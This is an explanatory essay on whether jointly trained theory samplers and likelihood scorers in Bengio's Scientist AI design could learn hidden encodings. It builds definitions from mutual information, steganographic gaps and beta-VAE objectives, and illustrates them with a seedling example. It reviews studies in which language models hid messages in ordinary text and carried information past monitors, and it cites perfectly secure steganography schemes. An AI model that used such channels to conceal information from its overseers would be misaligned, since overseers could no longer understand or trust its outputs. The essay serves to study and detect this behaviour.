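# Do theory generators and neural likelihood scorers learn hidden encodings when trained together?

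## What are theory samplers and likelihood scorers, and how are they trained together?

A theory sampler is a neural network that takes in a set of data and writes possible explanations of it, in ordinary language or in logic. A likelihood scorer is a neural network that takes in one of those explanations and estimates how probable the data would be if the explanation were true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design of this kind, called Scientist AI, as a safer alternative to AI agents (systems that pursue goals by acting in the world). The paper treats humans' ability to understand why the system gives its answers as a core safety requirement, and readable theories are a large part of its plan for meeting that requirement. But a readable theory only helps if the score depends on what the theory means to its reader. When the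 sampler and the scorer learn from each other, the wording of a theory could come to contain information about the data that isn't part of its plain meaning.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The vocabulary comes from Bayesian statistics and can be explained with a small invented example. A grower raises twelve seedlings, six under red lamps and six under white, and notes which end up tall and which short. One theory is "Red light makes seedlings taller." Nine of the seedlings fit this theory. Of the other three, seedling 3 stayed short under a red lamp, while seedlings 8 and 11 grew tall under white lamps.

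The likelihood of a theory is the probability of exactly these results if the theory is true. Calculating it requires an assumption about how strongly red light affects the seedlings. Suppose the theory gives each seedling an 80% chance of turning out as expected. Its likelihood is 0.8⁹ × 0.2³, or about 0.00107. A rival theory, "The colour of the light makes no difference," gives each seedling a 50% chance of being tall, so its likelihood is 0.5¹², or about 0.00024. Both numbers are tiny because any exact pattern of twelve results is improbable. Only their ratio matters when comparing the theories, and it favours the red-light theory by 4.4 to 1.

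The prior is the probability a theory has before anyone looks at the data. In Scientist AI, it favors short theories, halving with each extra bit needed to express the theory. This discourages theories that fit the data simply by listing exceptions. Suppose the theory becomes "Red light makes seedlings taller, except for numbers 3, 8 and 11, where it is the other way round." All twelve seedlings now fit, and the likelihood rises 64-fold to 0.8¹², or about 0.069. But picking out three seedlings from twelve takes nearly eight bits, and expressing the rest of the exception brings the total to roughly ten. Those ten bits divide the prior by 1,024, which outweighs the 64-fold gain in likelihood.

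The posterior combines the two. For a theory *T* and data *D*,

$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(T)\,P(D \mid T)}{\sum_{T'} P(T')\,P(D \mid T')}$$

where *P(T)* is the prior, *P(D | T)* is the likelihood, and the sum underneath runs over every theory under consideration. If the two short theories start with equal priors and there are no other candidates, the result is as follows.

| Theory | Relative prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
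|---|---|---|---|
| Red light makes seedlings taller | 1 | 0.00107 | 77.5% |
| The colour of the light makes no difference | 1 | 0.00024 | 17.6% |
| Red light makes seedlings taller, except for 3, 8 and 11 | 1/1,024 | 0.0687 | 4.8% |

The favoured theory leaves three seedlings unexplained, which is the right outcome given this evidence. But any text that let a scorer identify those three seedlings would give a likelihood up to 64 times higher.

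### Why a network learns to sample theories

A table can hold three theories, but the sum in the formula runs over every theory that someone could write down, which is too many to list. Older methods move from theory to theory in controlled random steps, but Bengio and colleagues consider these methods too slow and inaccurate for the purpose. They prefer to do most of the computation once, in advance, by training a neural network that then produces theories quickly for whatever data it receives. This is called amortised inference.

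The network should draw each theory with a frequency equal to its posterior probability. A network trained only to maximise the score could write the red-light theory every time, whereas one that matches the posterior writes "makes no difference" in roughly one draw out of six. The 2025 proposal bases a safety argument on this difference. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but only one predicts that some action will cause harm. A system that has settled on the other theory will approve the action with full confidence, while a system that averages over both will report a substantial risk.

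A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is one way to train such a sampler. It is a network that builds an object step by step, with training that makes the chance of ending up with any given object proportional to a reward. Here the object is a text, the steps are words, and the reward is prior times likelihood. One common form of the training loss, for a text that the network writes from left to right, is

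$$\big(\log Z + \log q(T \mid D) - \log P(T) - \log P(D \mid T)\big)^2$$

where *q(T | D)* is the probability that the sampler writes *T* when given *D*, and *Z* is a number that the network learns along the way. If the loss is zero for every text, *q* is exactly the posterior and *Z* is the sum that nobody could compute directly. Suppose that the sampler currently writes the red-light theory only twice as often as "makes no difference." The correct ratio is 4.4, so the two losses can't both be zero, and training shifts probability towards the red-light theory until they are.

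Unlike most generative AI, this sampler has no examples of what it should produce, so it can learn how good a theory is only by trying it and getting a score. Bengio and colleagues compare it to someone with poor sight mapping a mountain range with only an altimeter. Just as that person could miss whole mountains, the sampler can miss whole groups of good theories. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in narrow domains. The scorer matters even more here, because a sampler that learns only from scores will learn to produce whatever the scorer rewards.

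### The Scientist AI design

Scientist AI has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model is the sampler, which generates theories from observations. Each theory is made of statements in natural or formal language, linked as causes and effects. The inference machine is a neural network that takes a question and a candidate answer and returns a probability, in principle by averaging over all the theories, weighted by their posterior probability.

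Bengio and colleagues deliberately use whole statements because they want the probability that a claim is true, separate from the probability of choosing certain words to express it. "Red light makes seedlings taller" and "Seedlings grow taller under red light" express the same claim, but a language model will give them different probabilities because of style alone. Whether training would preserve the intended separation between content and wording still needs checking.

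The designers ask for readability only in the theories. They say in passing that the inference machinery "does not need to be as interpretable," and compare it to the fast judgements a physicist makes about water in daily life, which she can't put into words even though she can write down the laws governing a flowing liquid. This seems reasonable as long as the inference machinery only works out what the theories imply.

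Section 3.5.3 of the proposal gives the inference machine a second role. The 80% figure in the seedling example was arbitrary, since the theory "Red light makes seedlings taller" contains no such number and doesn't mention watering, seed stock or the distance to the lamp. A proper likelihood has to average over everything the theory leaves unspecified, which is infeasible to compute for all but simple theories. The proposal therefore suggests that, in practice, the inference machine itself may estimate the likelihood of the data under each theory. This means that a network people can't read would score theories they can. The theories would also influence the network, because the proposal calls for training the inference machine on synthetic data generated from the world model's theories.

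They do discuss one side effect. A theory that takes a lot of computation to use will get a poor likelihood estimate, so the system will tend to drop quantum physics in favour of chemistry when the molecules get large, and chemistry in favour of biology when the systems get larger still. They present this as a reason why science has higher-level theories at all, and that may be right. But it also means that a score depends on both what the theory implies and what this particular network can do with this particular text. If the network does better with some texts than with others, the reason may not be their plain meaning.

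The same passage implies that the proposal's claim elsewhere, that training has a single correct answer, holds only while the scorer is fixed. For a given prior and likelihood, exactly one distribution is proportional to their product, and a perfectly trained sampler must match it. If the likelihood comes from a network that is still learning, the sampler's target changes whenever the scorer does. The proposal predicts that the prior will penalise hidden content because it makes a theory longer, but whether it does depends on how much extra length a hidden message needs.

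### What came after the 2025 proposal

In a later talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio put language at the centre of the design. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge," the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally.) A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly. Bengio explained that variables in older models get their meaning from examples of their values, which latent variables don't have. In Scientist AI, a piece of text gives the variable its meaning. For example, "Red light makes seedlings taller" is the name of a variable that is either true or false, and a network that has learned how language works should be able to interpret the name even if it has never seen the variable's value.

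When an audience member asked him which part of the programme was most likely to prove hard, he said that the meaning of a latent variable might drift into something else. He said he had arguments that it shouldn't but couldn't completely rule it out, and he suggested building tests to check that the system interprets these statements the same way a normal language model does.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of the design so far. The sampler, now called the Explainer, proposes statements that might help explain a given piece of data, and the scorer, now called the Predictor, assigns them probabilities. If the grower's notebook contains the sentence "red light makes seedlings taller," the training data record only that the grower wrote it. The Explainer must also propose the statement that red light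 really does make seedlings taller, and the Predictor must assign that statement a probability. The Predictor receives gradients through these probabilities, which are the signals that adjust a network's weights during training, so it learns from statements the Explainer proposed.

Bengio and colleagues do not intend to start the Predictor from an existing language model, although they think experiments that do so could be informative. They explicitly assume, based on informal arguments, that the Predictor will read statements in the intended way rather than give them hidden meanings, and they recommend testing this in any concrete implementation.

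There may not be an implementation to test yet. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, described the 2026 paper as a mathematical framework in its release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). In September 2026, LawZero announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany for a system that "is being developed" (LawZero, 2026). It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. None of these documents reports results from a trained Scientist AI, so for now any evidence about hidden encodings has to come from similar systems.

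### Four ways to train the pair

Those systems differ in what the scorer learns from while the sampler is learning, and there are four main arrangements.

To use a frozen scorer, developers train one beforehand or take an existing language model, then keep its weights fixed while the sampler learns. A given text therefore gets the same likelihood throughout training. Edward Hu, Moksh Jain and colleagues worked this way in the basic setup of *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2023). In place of theories, they used chains of reasoning that lead from a question to an answer. They used a GFlowNet objective to train one copy of a language model to write these chains, and scored the chains with a fixed language model. Bengio and colleagues mention this work as similar to how Scientist AI might generate short explanations when it answers a query.

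A separately trained scorer never learns from the theories of the sampler it will judge. It might instead learn from old horticulture papers and their measurements, or from theories written by an unrelated sampler. Its developers can keep improving it as new material comes in. The proposed Scientist AI takes nearly the opposite approach. According to the 2025 paper, its inference machine could in principle learn from the world model's synthetic data alone.

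In joint training with separate weights, the sampler and scorer remain two networks, but the scorer learns from the sampler's output. GFlowNet-EM, a method published in 2023, alternates between two steps. In the first, the scorer stays fixed while a GFlowNet learns to sample hidden explanations in proportion to their posterior probability. In the second, the GFlowNet stays fixed and supplies explanations, and training adjusts the scorer's weights to make the data more probable given those explanations. The explanations in that work were parse trees and discrete codes for images, which have no everyday meaning to lose. Sentences about seedlings do have an everyday meaning, and it could be lost because the scorer is trained to predict seedlings 3, 8 and 11 correctly from whatever text the sampler has attached to the data, using any feature of the text that helps.

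Joint training with shared weights uses one network as both sampler and scorer. A language model can fill both roles without modification. It writes a theory given the data, and the probability it assigns to a written record of the data given the theory serves as the likelihood. Sharing weights saves memory and computation. It also means that every update to the sampler changes the scorer, so phrasing habits the network learns while writing theories may affect how it reads them. The 2026 version of Scientist AI counts as joint training whether or not its Explainer and Predictor share weights, because the Predictor learns from the Explainer's statements. The definition of the Explainer leaves open whether they do.

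## What would count as a hidden encoding?

A theory is supposed to carry information about the data. "Red light makes seedlings taller, except for numbers 3, 8 and 11" carries quite a lot, but does so openly, so anyone who reads it knows what its score is based on. A hidden encoding is information about the data that a theory carries beyond its overt meaning and that the scorer uses. The overt meaning is what a competent reader who took no part in the training understands the theory to claim about the data. It excludes any remark or digit that such a reader would ignore because it makes no difference to how tall a seedling should be.

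### A definition in two parts

Write *D* for the data, *T* for the text of the theory and *m(T)* for its overt meaning. The first part of the definition is

$$I(D; T \mid m(T)) > 0$$

The left-hand side is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much the exact text reveals about the data to someone who already knows the text's overt meaning and the sampler's habits. Since the text determines its overt meaning, this equals *H(D | m(T)) − H(D | T)*, where *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the data, in bits. The mutual information is an average over many data sets, so it describes how a sampler writes in general and can't be calculated from a single sentence.

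Suppose the sampler writes theories for hundreds of trays of twelve seedlings, and in half of the trays seedling 3 goes against the red-light theory. When seedling 3 fits, the sampler writes "Red light makes seedlings taller." When it doesn't fit, the sampler writes "Seedlings grow taller under red light." Both sentences have the same overt meaning, but a reader can tell from the wording whether seedling 3 fits, so the wording carries one bit of information that the meaning doesn't. It carries about half a bit if the sampler follows this pattern only nine times in ten, and zero bits if the sampler picks between the sentences at random.

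The second part is that the scorer's output depends on this information. Suppose two trays received the same theory in different wordings, and we swap the wordings. If the scorer is using the code, it will assign each tray's results a lower probability after the swap.

Wording can carry information about the data without being a hidden encoding, because it picks up traces of the data for ordinary reasons. A sampler may write "sprouts" because the grower's notebook does, and growers who say "sprouts" may happen to keep colder greenhouses. The word then carries information about the heights. But if the scorer treats "sprouts" and "seedlings" alike, the choice of word doesn't affect the score, and the reader isn't misled about what the score depends on.

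Experiments with language models show that a text can contain a hidden message without the reader using it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, told three models to hide short messages in ordinary-looking answers and collected 7,200 answers. In 168 cases, a mechanical check could reconstruct the message from the text but the model reading it could not. They also edited some of the texts so that the hidden message changed by one character. After 44 of these 58 edits, the reading model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, still gave the original message, and it gave the new one after only four. (It may have been correcting towards a more likely word, since it gave the new message after 48 of 49 edits that replaced the whole message.) So a correct answer doesn't prove that a reader took the information from the text. Showing that requires changing the text and checking whether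 the output changes with it.

Dependence on wording alone doesn't count as a hidden encoding either. A scorer might give higher likelihoods to theories written in formal prose. If the sampler's choice between formal and casual prose has nothing to do with the data, the wording carries no information about the data, and the scorer is making a mistake that it could make without ever having trained alongside a sampler.

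### Puli and colleagues: information in what was selected

Research on a different kind of explanation has already addressed much of this question. In some systems, one network explains a classification by selecting the parts of the input that matter, such as a few words of a review, and a second network predicts the label from those parts alone. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) notes that if the two networks are trained jointly, the first could select a full stop whenever the label is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The second would then predict the label perfectly, even though the selected punctuation does nothing to explain the classification.

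Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned this worry into a definition. Their example is a method that explains diagnoses of pneumonia or the common cold. It shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when it isn't. A height of 175 cm says nothing about pneumonia, but the fact that the method chose to show a height gives the diagnosis away. In symbols, an explanation encodes if

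$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

for some set of explanations that actually occurs. Here *y* is the label, *x_v = a* means that the selected inputs have the values *a*, and *E_v* records whether the method selected those particular inputs. The crossed-out symbol means that the label and the selection are still statistically related once the values are known.

Puli and colleagues prove that encoding occurs only when the selected values don't already determine the selection and the selection adds information about the label beyond what those values provide. A method that selects inputs at random meets only the first condition, so it doesn't encode. The paper also proposes a measure, ENCODE-METER, which is zero exactly when there is no encoding. Like *I(D; T | m(T))*, it is a conditional mutual information, with the label in place of the data, the selection in place of the text, and the selected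 values in place of the overt meaning.

Their test on a language model is a good illustration because nobody trained the model to encode anything. They gave Llama 3 a set of short reviews, such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow," each followed by either "That is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The model had to predict the sentiment about the film and list every word it had relied on. With the first ending it listed only "hollow," and with the second only "resplendent." On more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the ending that determined which adjective that was, so someone reading the list would conclude that only the adjective mattered.

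The definition works well for the first half of the problem with theories but doesn't cover the second, because it counts any dependence between label and selection, even if no network exploits it. It is also harder to apply to theories in practice, because a computer can read off the values of selected inputs, but a reader has to judge the overt meaning of a sentence. Puli and colleagues point out that free-text explanations can encode too, but leave extending the definition to such explanations for future work.

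### Anwar and colleagues: what different readers can use

Another approach avoids having to write down the overt meaning at all. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, compare how much a text helps two readers. (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one.) They work with usable information, which depends on who is reading. A note in French contains plenty of information, but none that a reader of English alone can use. They measure a reader's usable information as the improvement in its performance on some task when it gets the text. The Receiver is the reader suspected of knowing a code, and the Sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't know it. The steganographic gap is

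$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}$$

that is, the Receiver's usable information minus the Sentinel's. For theories, the scorer is the Receiver, a competent outsider is the Sentinel, and the task is to predict the data. Suppose the sampler writes "Red light makes seedlings taller" in a phrasing that tells the scorer which three seedlings are exceptions. Using the likelihoods from the seedling example, and measuring performance by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual results, the gap works out like this:

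| Reader | Probability of the results without the theory | With the theory | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | 0.00024 | 0.0687 | 8.1 bits |
| Outside reader | 0.00024 | 0.00107 | 2.1 bits |

The gap is six bits. Nearly three quarters of what the scorer gets out of the sentence is closed to the person reading it. (A real measurement would average over many trays.)

The comparison also shows when an odd way of writing is harmless. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary. They constructed the data so that nationality determined the outcome, and they rewarded the model for a negative tone about English applicants and a positive tone about Welsh ones. The trained model decided correctly about 90% of the time, but an untrained model that read the same summaries did about as well, at about 88%,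 because the tone was easy to recognise. There was no positive gap, so the summaries were not steganographic by this definition. A human reader would see that a summary was unfavourable, though perhaps not that nationality was the reason.

This approach suits theories written as text, since Anwar and colleagues developed it on text, and the data provide a ready-made task. Its weakness is that it requires measuring both readers fairly. A tester could mistake plain text for a code by underestimating what the Sentinel can do, or miss a real code by underestimating the Receiver. Anwar and colleagues mostly measure accuracy, partly because probabilities from different models are hard to compare and vary with style. A likelihood scorer outputs such probabilities, so a measured gap of half a bit would be very weak evidence of an encoding. The paper's formal definition also uses the best performance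 that a whole class of readers could achieve, whereas for theories we need to know what one particular scorer does.

I(D; T | m(T)) therefore still defines a hidden encoding better than the gap does, but the gap is usually better for judging whether one exists.

### Hard cases with the seedlings

**A synonym that marks a leftover plant.** The sampler writes "young plants" instead of "seedlings" whenever a plant under the white lamps has grown tall, contrary to the theory, and the scorer has learned to predict such a plant from the phrase. This is about as clear a case of hidden encoding as there could be. Anwar and colleagues planted a similar code in their loan summaries, using "employment" for English applicants and "job" for Welsh ones. The model that could read the code made the right decision every time. A model trained only on ordinary summaries was right 73% of the time, close to the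 roughly 70% possible from the financial facts alone.

**An ordinary word can take on a private sense.** The theory is "Red light makes vigorous seedlings taller," but for the sampler and scorer "vigorous" has come to mean "in the back row," where the lamps hang lower. This is also a hidden encoding, and arguably a worse one than "young plants," because the reader comes away believing something false rather than just missing information. It is the drift in meaning that Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out.

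The formula misses an extreme version of this case. Suppose the pair came to use "red" for white and "white" for red. The overt meaning would then determine the text, so *I(D; T | m(T))* would be zero, even though the reader would believe the reverse of what the score was based on. Mutual information measures what someone who knew the code could extract, and that person could decode the overt meaning as easily as the text. The definition in words still applies, because the information the scorer uses is not the theory's overt meaning. The steganographic gap also detects the swap, provided the outside reader still takes "red" to mean red.

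A theory might contain **a needlessly precise constant**, such as "Red light makes seedlings 1.30117 times as tall" instead of "1.3 times as tall." Seedlings vary far too much for the last three digits to change any prediction. But those digits have 1,000 possible combinations, more than enough to identify three exceptions among twelve seedlings, since there are only 220 ways to pick three. The extra digits are a hidden encoding if the scorer uses them to find the exceptions, and clutter if it in effect rounds the number. The "1.3" also comes from the data, but it belongs to the overt meaning because a reader can see what it implies.

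**A true but irrelevant fact.** The sampler adds "The greenhouse door is green" when seedling 3 is an exception and "The greenhouse roof is glass" when it isn't. Both statements are true, and the reader understands them. The choice between them carries the signal, as with height and hair colour in the pneumonia example, and it is a hidden encoding if the scorer has learned to read it. This case is also why overt meaning is limited to claims about the data. If *m(T)* included the colour of the door, the formula would treat the message as overt meaning and give zero. A statement that the door stood open on a frosty night would be a proper part of the theory, because a gardener could use it too.

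**Background knowledge that every expert shares is not a hidden encoding.** For example, the scorer has learned that pots at the edge of a tray dry out faster, and the notebook gives each seedling's position. So under the theory "Red light makes seedlings taller", it gives seedling 3, which is at the edge, a higher probability of staying short. The theory doesn't mention any of this, but every likelihood depends on some background knowledge. The scorer would apply the same knowledge to any paraphrase of the theory, and a horticulturist would reason the same way. It would be a hidden encoding if the scorer used a particular phrase as a signal to apply the knowledge, and the phrase had no such meaning to a horticulturist.

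**Garbled text.** Suppose the sampler writes "red tall lamp seedling lamp the makes." Whether this is a hidden encoding depends on how the scorer uses it. If the garbling varies with the data and the scorer predicts better because of it, both parts of the definition hold, and the text has almost no overt meaning. Anyone can see that something is wrong, but "hidden" refers to the content of the message. If the garbling is a side effect of training and doesn't help the scorer predict, there is no encoding. Anwar and colleagues make the same point about strange wording in the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, which could be encoded reasoning or harmless. In practice, the garbled theory worries me less than "young plants" because nobody is likely to trust garbled text.

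### Which reader?

These verdicts all depend on who the competent reader is. Gardeners call a seedling "leggy" when it has grown tall and thin for lack of light. "Seedlings under the white lamps are leggy" therefore tells a gardener why some of them are tall, while a layman may learn only that they are tall. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), which classifies the ways people disguise what they write online, includes a similar case, in which a word spelled in another script stays clear to multilingual readers but becomes obscure to everyone else.

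Anwar and colleagues measured how much the choice of reader matters. They trained a model to track coin flips using code words, with "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. A reader that had learned none of the code words missed 92% of the information that the model could use. A reader that knew only "Sun" and "Moon" missed 29%. In a related test with the two-word code, outside readers given more time to reason missed less of this information and more often worked out what the words meant.

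For theories, the sensible choice of reader is a specialist in the subject who took no part in the training and who reads the theory without the sampler's earlier theories to compare it with. Almost any physics paper would count as a hidden encoding if the reader were a layman, and "young plants" might count as plain English if the reader were a codebreaker with thousands of examples. Anwar and colleagues similarly suggest using human overseers, or models that approximate human understanding, as the Sentinel. They also recommend trying several Sentinels of different ability, because a gap that persists with very capable readers is less likely to be due to the first reader's weakness.

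### Encoding without intent

The definition does not require a motive. Joint training could produce a code even if neither network represents a human reader. Deliberate deception would require a system to choose its words to give the reader a false belief. A system could do this without a code, by stating a false theory in plain words.

These measurements can't show whether a model encodes information deliberately. Anwar and colleagues note that a positive gap may come from a sender that is hiding something or from a Sentinel that is less capable than the Receiver. In 706 of their texts, Tailor and colleagues could reconstruct the message from patterns in word lengths or initial letters that the instructions hadn't specified. They treat this as evidence that the message was recoverable, not necessarily that the model intended the pattern. Those models were told to hide something, but Llama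 3 was told to list everything it relied on, and its explanations still encoded information. A claim that a sampler is deceiving its readers would need separate evidence about why it chose its words.

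## Does the training objective reward hidden encodings?

Training moves a sampler and a scorer towards whatever raises their shared objective. A hidden encoding raises it if the penalty for departing from the prior is lighter than the exact Bayesian one, or if the scorer has weaknesses in predicting the data without help. With the exact penalty and a scorer that has no such weaknesses, a hidden encoding leaves the objective unchanged.

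### The objective

The usual objective for such a pair comes from variational inference, a family of methods that turn the search for a posterior into an optimisation problem. As before, *q(T | D)* is the probability that the sampler writes theory *T* when given data *D*, and *P(T)* is the prior. Write *s(D | T)* for the scorer's estimate of the likelihood. Training then maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{T \sim q(T \mid D)} \log s(D \mid T) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(T \mid D)\,\|\,P(T)\big)\Big]$$

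where the outer average runs over data sets. The first term is higher when the scorer finds the data probable under the theories the sampler writes. The second term is a penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, here in bits. Suppose the prior gives eight wordings equal probability. If the sampler picks among them at random, the divergence is zero. If it always writes the same one, the divergence is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The prior weight β sets the price of each bit.

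This is the objective of the β-variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network turns data into a code and a decoder network predicts the data from the code. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026) writes it with the signs reversed, as distortion plus β times rate, where distortion is how badly the decoder reconstructs the data and rate is the amount of information in the code. In our case the sampler is the encoder, the scorer is the decoder and the theory is the code. Much of what researchers have proved about autoencoders therefore applies to theories too.

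The effect of β is easiest to see while the scorer stays fixed. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, studied language models trained to maximise a reward minus β times their divergence from the original model. They showed that the best such model gives each text a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β). If the reward is the log-likelihood, this becomes

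$$q^*(T \mid D) \propto P(T)\, s(D \mid T)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 1 this is the Bayesian posterior. At β = 0.5 it squares the likelihood, as if the grower had observed every seedling twice. The theory that lists seedlings 3, 8 and 11 as exceptions has a likelihood 64 times that of the plain red-light theory and a prior 1,024 times lower, so at β = 1 it loses by 16 to 1. At β = 0.5 its likelihood advantage grows to 4,096 and it wins by 4 to 1. A low prior weight therefore encourages overfitting even when a theory states its exceptions openly.

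A developer might still choose a low weight, because it lets the sampler move further from the prior to reach a good score. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view so far gives limited practical guidance on choosing such settings.

### What the objective adds up to

The formula for *J* describes one data set at a time, but a code exists only across many. To see how the objective affects codes, we need to average *J* over data sets, using a scorer that has adapted to the sampler. Joint training tends to make the scorer adapt in this way. In *GFlowNet-EM for learning compositional latent variable models* (2023), for example, the scorer keeps learning from the sampler's explanations.

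Suppose the scorer has learned everything it can from this sampler. Its estimate *s(D | T)* then equals *q(D | T)*, the frequency with which each data set really occurs alongside that text. The average log-likelihood is minus the uncertainty about the data that remains once the text is known:

$$\mathbb{E}\log q(D \mid T) = -H(D \mid T) = -H(D) + I(D;T)$$

Here *H(D)* is the total uncertainty about the data, which training can't change, and *I(D; T)* is the information the texts carry about the data.

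The penalty also contains *I(D; T)*. Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, proved that the average divergence from the prior splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_D\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(T \mid D)\,\|\,P(T)\big) = I(D;T) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(T)\,\|\,P(T)\big)$$

where *q(T)* is how often the sampler writes *T* over all data sets together. A sampler can depart from the prior by fitting its text to each data set, which the mutual information measures. It can also have general habits, such as a fondness for long sentences whatever the data, and the last term measures those. Putting the pieces together gives

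$$J = -H(D) + (1-\beta)\,I(D;T) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(T)\,\|\,P(T)\big)$$

*InfoVAE* (Zhao, Song and Ermon, 2017) gives an equivalent formula in different notation, with an extra term that subtracts the average divergence between *q(D | T)* and *s(D | T)* when the scorer is not optimal.

The information in the texts is the sum of what their overt meaning conveys and what the wording adds:

$$I(D;T) = I(D;m(T)) + I(D;T \mid m(T))$$

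The second part is the quantity that defines a hidden encoding. Both parts are multiplied by the same factor, 1 − β. When β is below 1, each bit of information about the data raises the objective, whether the reader can see it or not. When β is 1, each bit raises the log-likelihood and the penalty by the same amount, so the objective doesn't change. When β is above 1, every bit lowers the objective, including the bits that a theory states openly. Raising β would therefore discourage hidden encodings, but it would discourage informative theories at the same rate.

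### Eight wordings and three leftover seedlings

In a simplified version of the seedling example, the grower has many trays of twelve seedlings. In each tray, nine seedlings always follow the red-light theory, while seedlings 3, 8 and 11 each independently follow it or go against it with equal probability. The theory therefore leaves three bits of uncertainty per tray. The prior allows eight equally probable wordings of the theory.

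A plain sampler picks a wording at random. The scorer gives each of the three leftover seedlings a probability of one half, so the log-likelihood is −3 bits and the penalty is zero. A coding sampler assigns one wording to each of the eight possible patterns of leftovers, and the scorer has learned which wording goes with which pattern. The scorer therefore predicts every seedling with certainty, so the log-likelihood is zero, but the penalty is 3β bits because the sampler writes one particular wording out of eight.

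| Prior weight β | Plain sampler | Coding sampler | Gain from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| 1 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 | 2.7 |

The tie at β = 1 can be explained by bits-back coding, a data compression technique. Suppose the sampler has to send a tray's results to someone in as few bits as possible, first sending the theory and then whatever the theory leaves open. The plain sampler uses three bits to specify a wording and three more for the leftover seedlings, for a total of six. But because the choice of wording was arbitrary, it could also have carried three bits of an unrelated message. As *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) puts it, auxiliary information can "piggyback on the choice of the latent code." The recipient gets those three bits back, so the net total for the tray is three. The coding sampler uses three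 bits for the wording and none for the leftovers, but it has no spare choice of wording to carry another message, so its net total is also three.

Freedom of wording is a channel that can carry information, and at β = 1 the objective scores all uses of its capacity as equally good. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point about autoencoders. With flexible enough networks, a model that ignores its code can score as well on the β = 1 objective as one that relies on it heavily.

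The coded use can mislead a reader even though it ties with plain use on the objective. The scorer gives the coded sentence a likelihood of 1, but would give the same claim in plain use 1/8. A person who looks only at that theory and its score would see data that fit eight times better than the sentence justifies. The discrepancy disappears only if she adds up the posterior over all eight wordings, because the other seven now get a likelihood of zero for this tray.

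Real wordings are not equally probable. Suppose one of the eight has half the prior probability and the other seven share the rest equally. A code that uses all eight equally often now writes the rare wordings too often, so at β = 1 it scores 0.46 bits below the plain sampler. A smaller code avoids this penalty. The sampler writes the common wording when seedling 3 fits the theory, and one of the other seven at random when it doesn't. Across all the trays, every wording appears exactly as often as it should under the prior, but the scorer learns one bit about seedling 3 from each theory. This code ties with the plain sampler at β = 1 and beats it by 0.9 bits at β = 0.1.

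Text can match the language prior overall and still carry a message. In steganography, a scheme is perfectly secure if texts carrying a message have exactly the same distribution as ordinary texts. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) defines this as a divergence of zero between the two distributions. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms that achieve it for any distribution of ordinary text. The last term of the formula therefore allows any code whose texts, taken together, match the language prior.

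### A limited scorer

Everything so far assumes that the scorer makes the best possible use of each text. Suppose the three leftover seedlings either all follow the theory or all go against it, with equal probability. Each tray then has only one bit of uncertainty, but the scorer treats the three seedlings as independent because it can't represent the connection between them.

With a plain sampler, the scorer still gives each leftover seedling a probability of one half, so the log-likelihood is −3 bits, two bits worse than it needs to be. If the sampler instead uses four of the wordings for trays where the three fit and the other four for trays where they don't, the scorer can use the wording to predict all three correctly, and the log-likelihood rises to zero. Treating the seedlings as independent no longer lowers the log-likelihood, because once the answer is known, no correlation between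 them remains. Restricting the choice to four of the eight wordings carries a one-bit penalty, so at β = 1 this one-bit code raises the objective by two bits, from −3 to −1.

The extra term in Zhao and colleagues' formula accounts for the difference. Under the plain sampler, the scorer's estimates diverge from the truth by two bits, and the code removes that divergence. A moderately higher prior weight wouldn't prevent this, because the code gains three bits of log-likelihood for a penalty of β, so the objective favors the code whenever β is below 3.

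In *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) used the bits-back argument to explain this pattern in general. They argued that an autoencoder with a powerful decoder often ignores its code because doing so is usually optimal, whereas earlier researchers had blamed difficulties in training. If the decoder can predict some regularity in the data by itself, putting the same information in the code doesn't shorten the total description of the data, and any imperfection in the encoder makes it longer. Only what the decoder can't model by itself goes into the code. They turned this into a design method. To get a code that describes the overall shape of an image but not its texture, they let the decoder see only a small window of neighbouring pixels, which is enough to predict texture but not shape. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) likewise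 states that a standard model will use its code only if the decoder's capacity is "sufficiently restricted."

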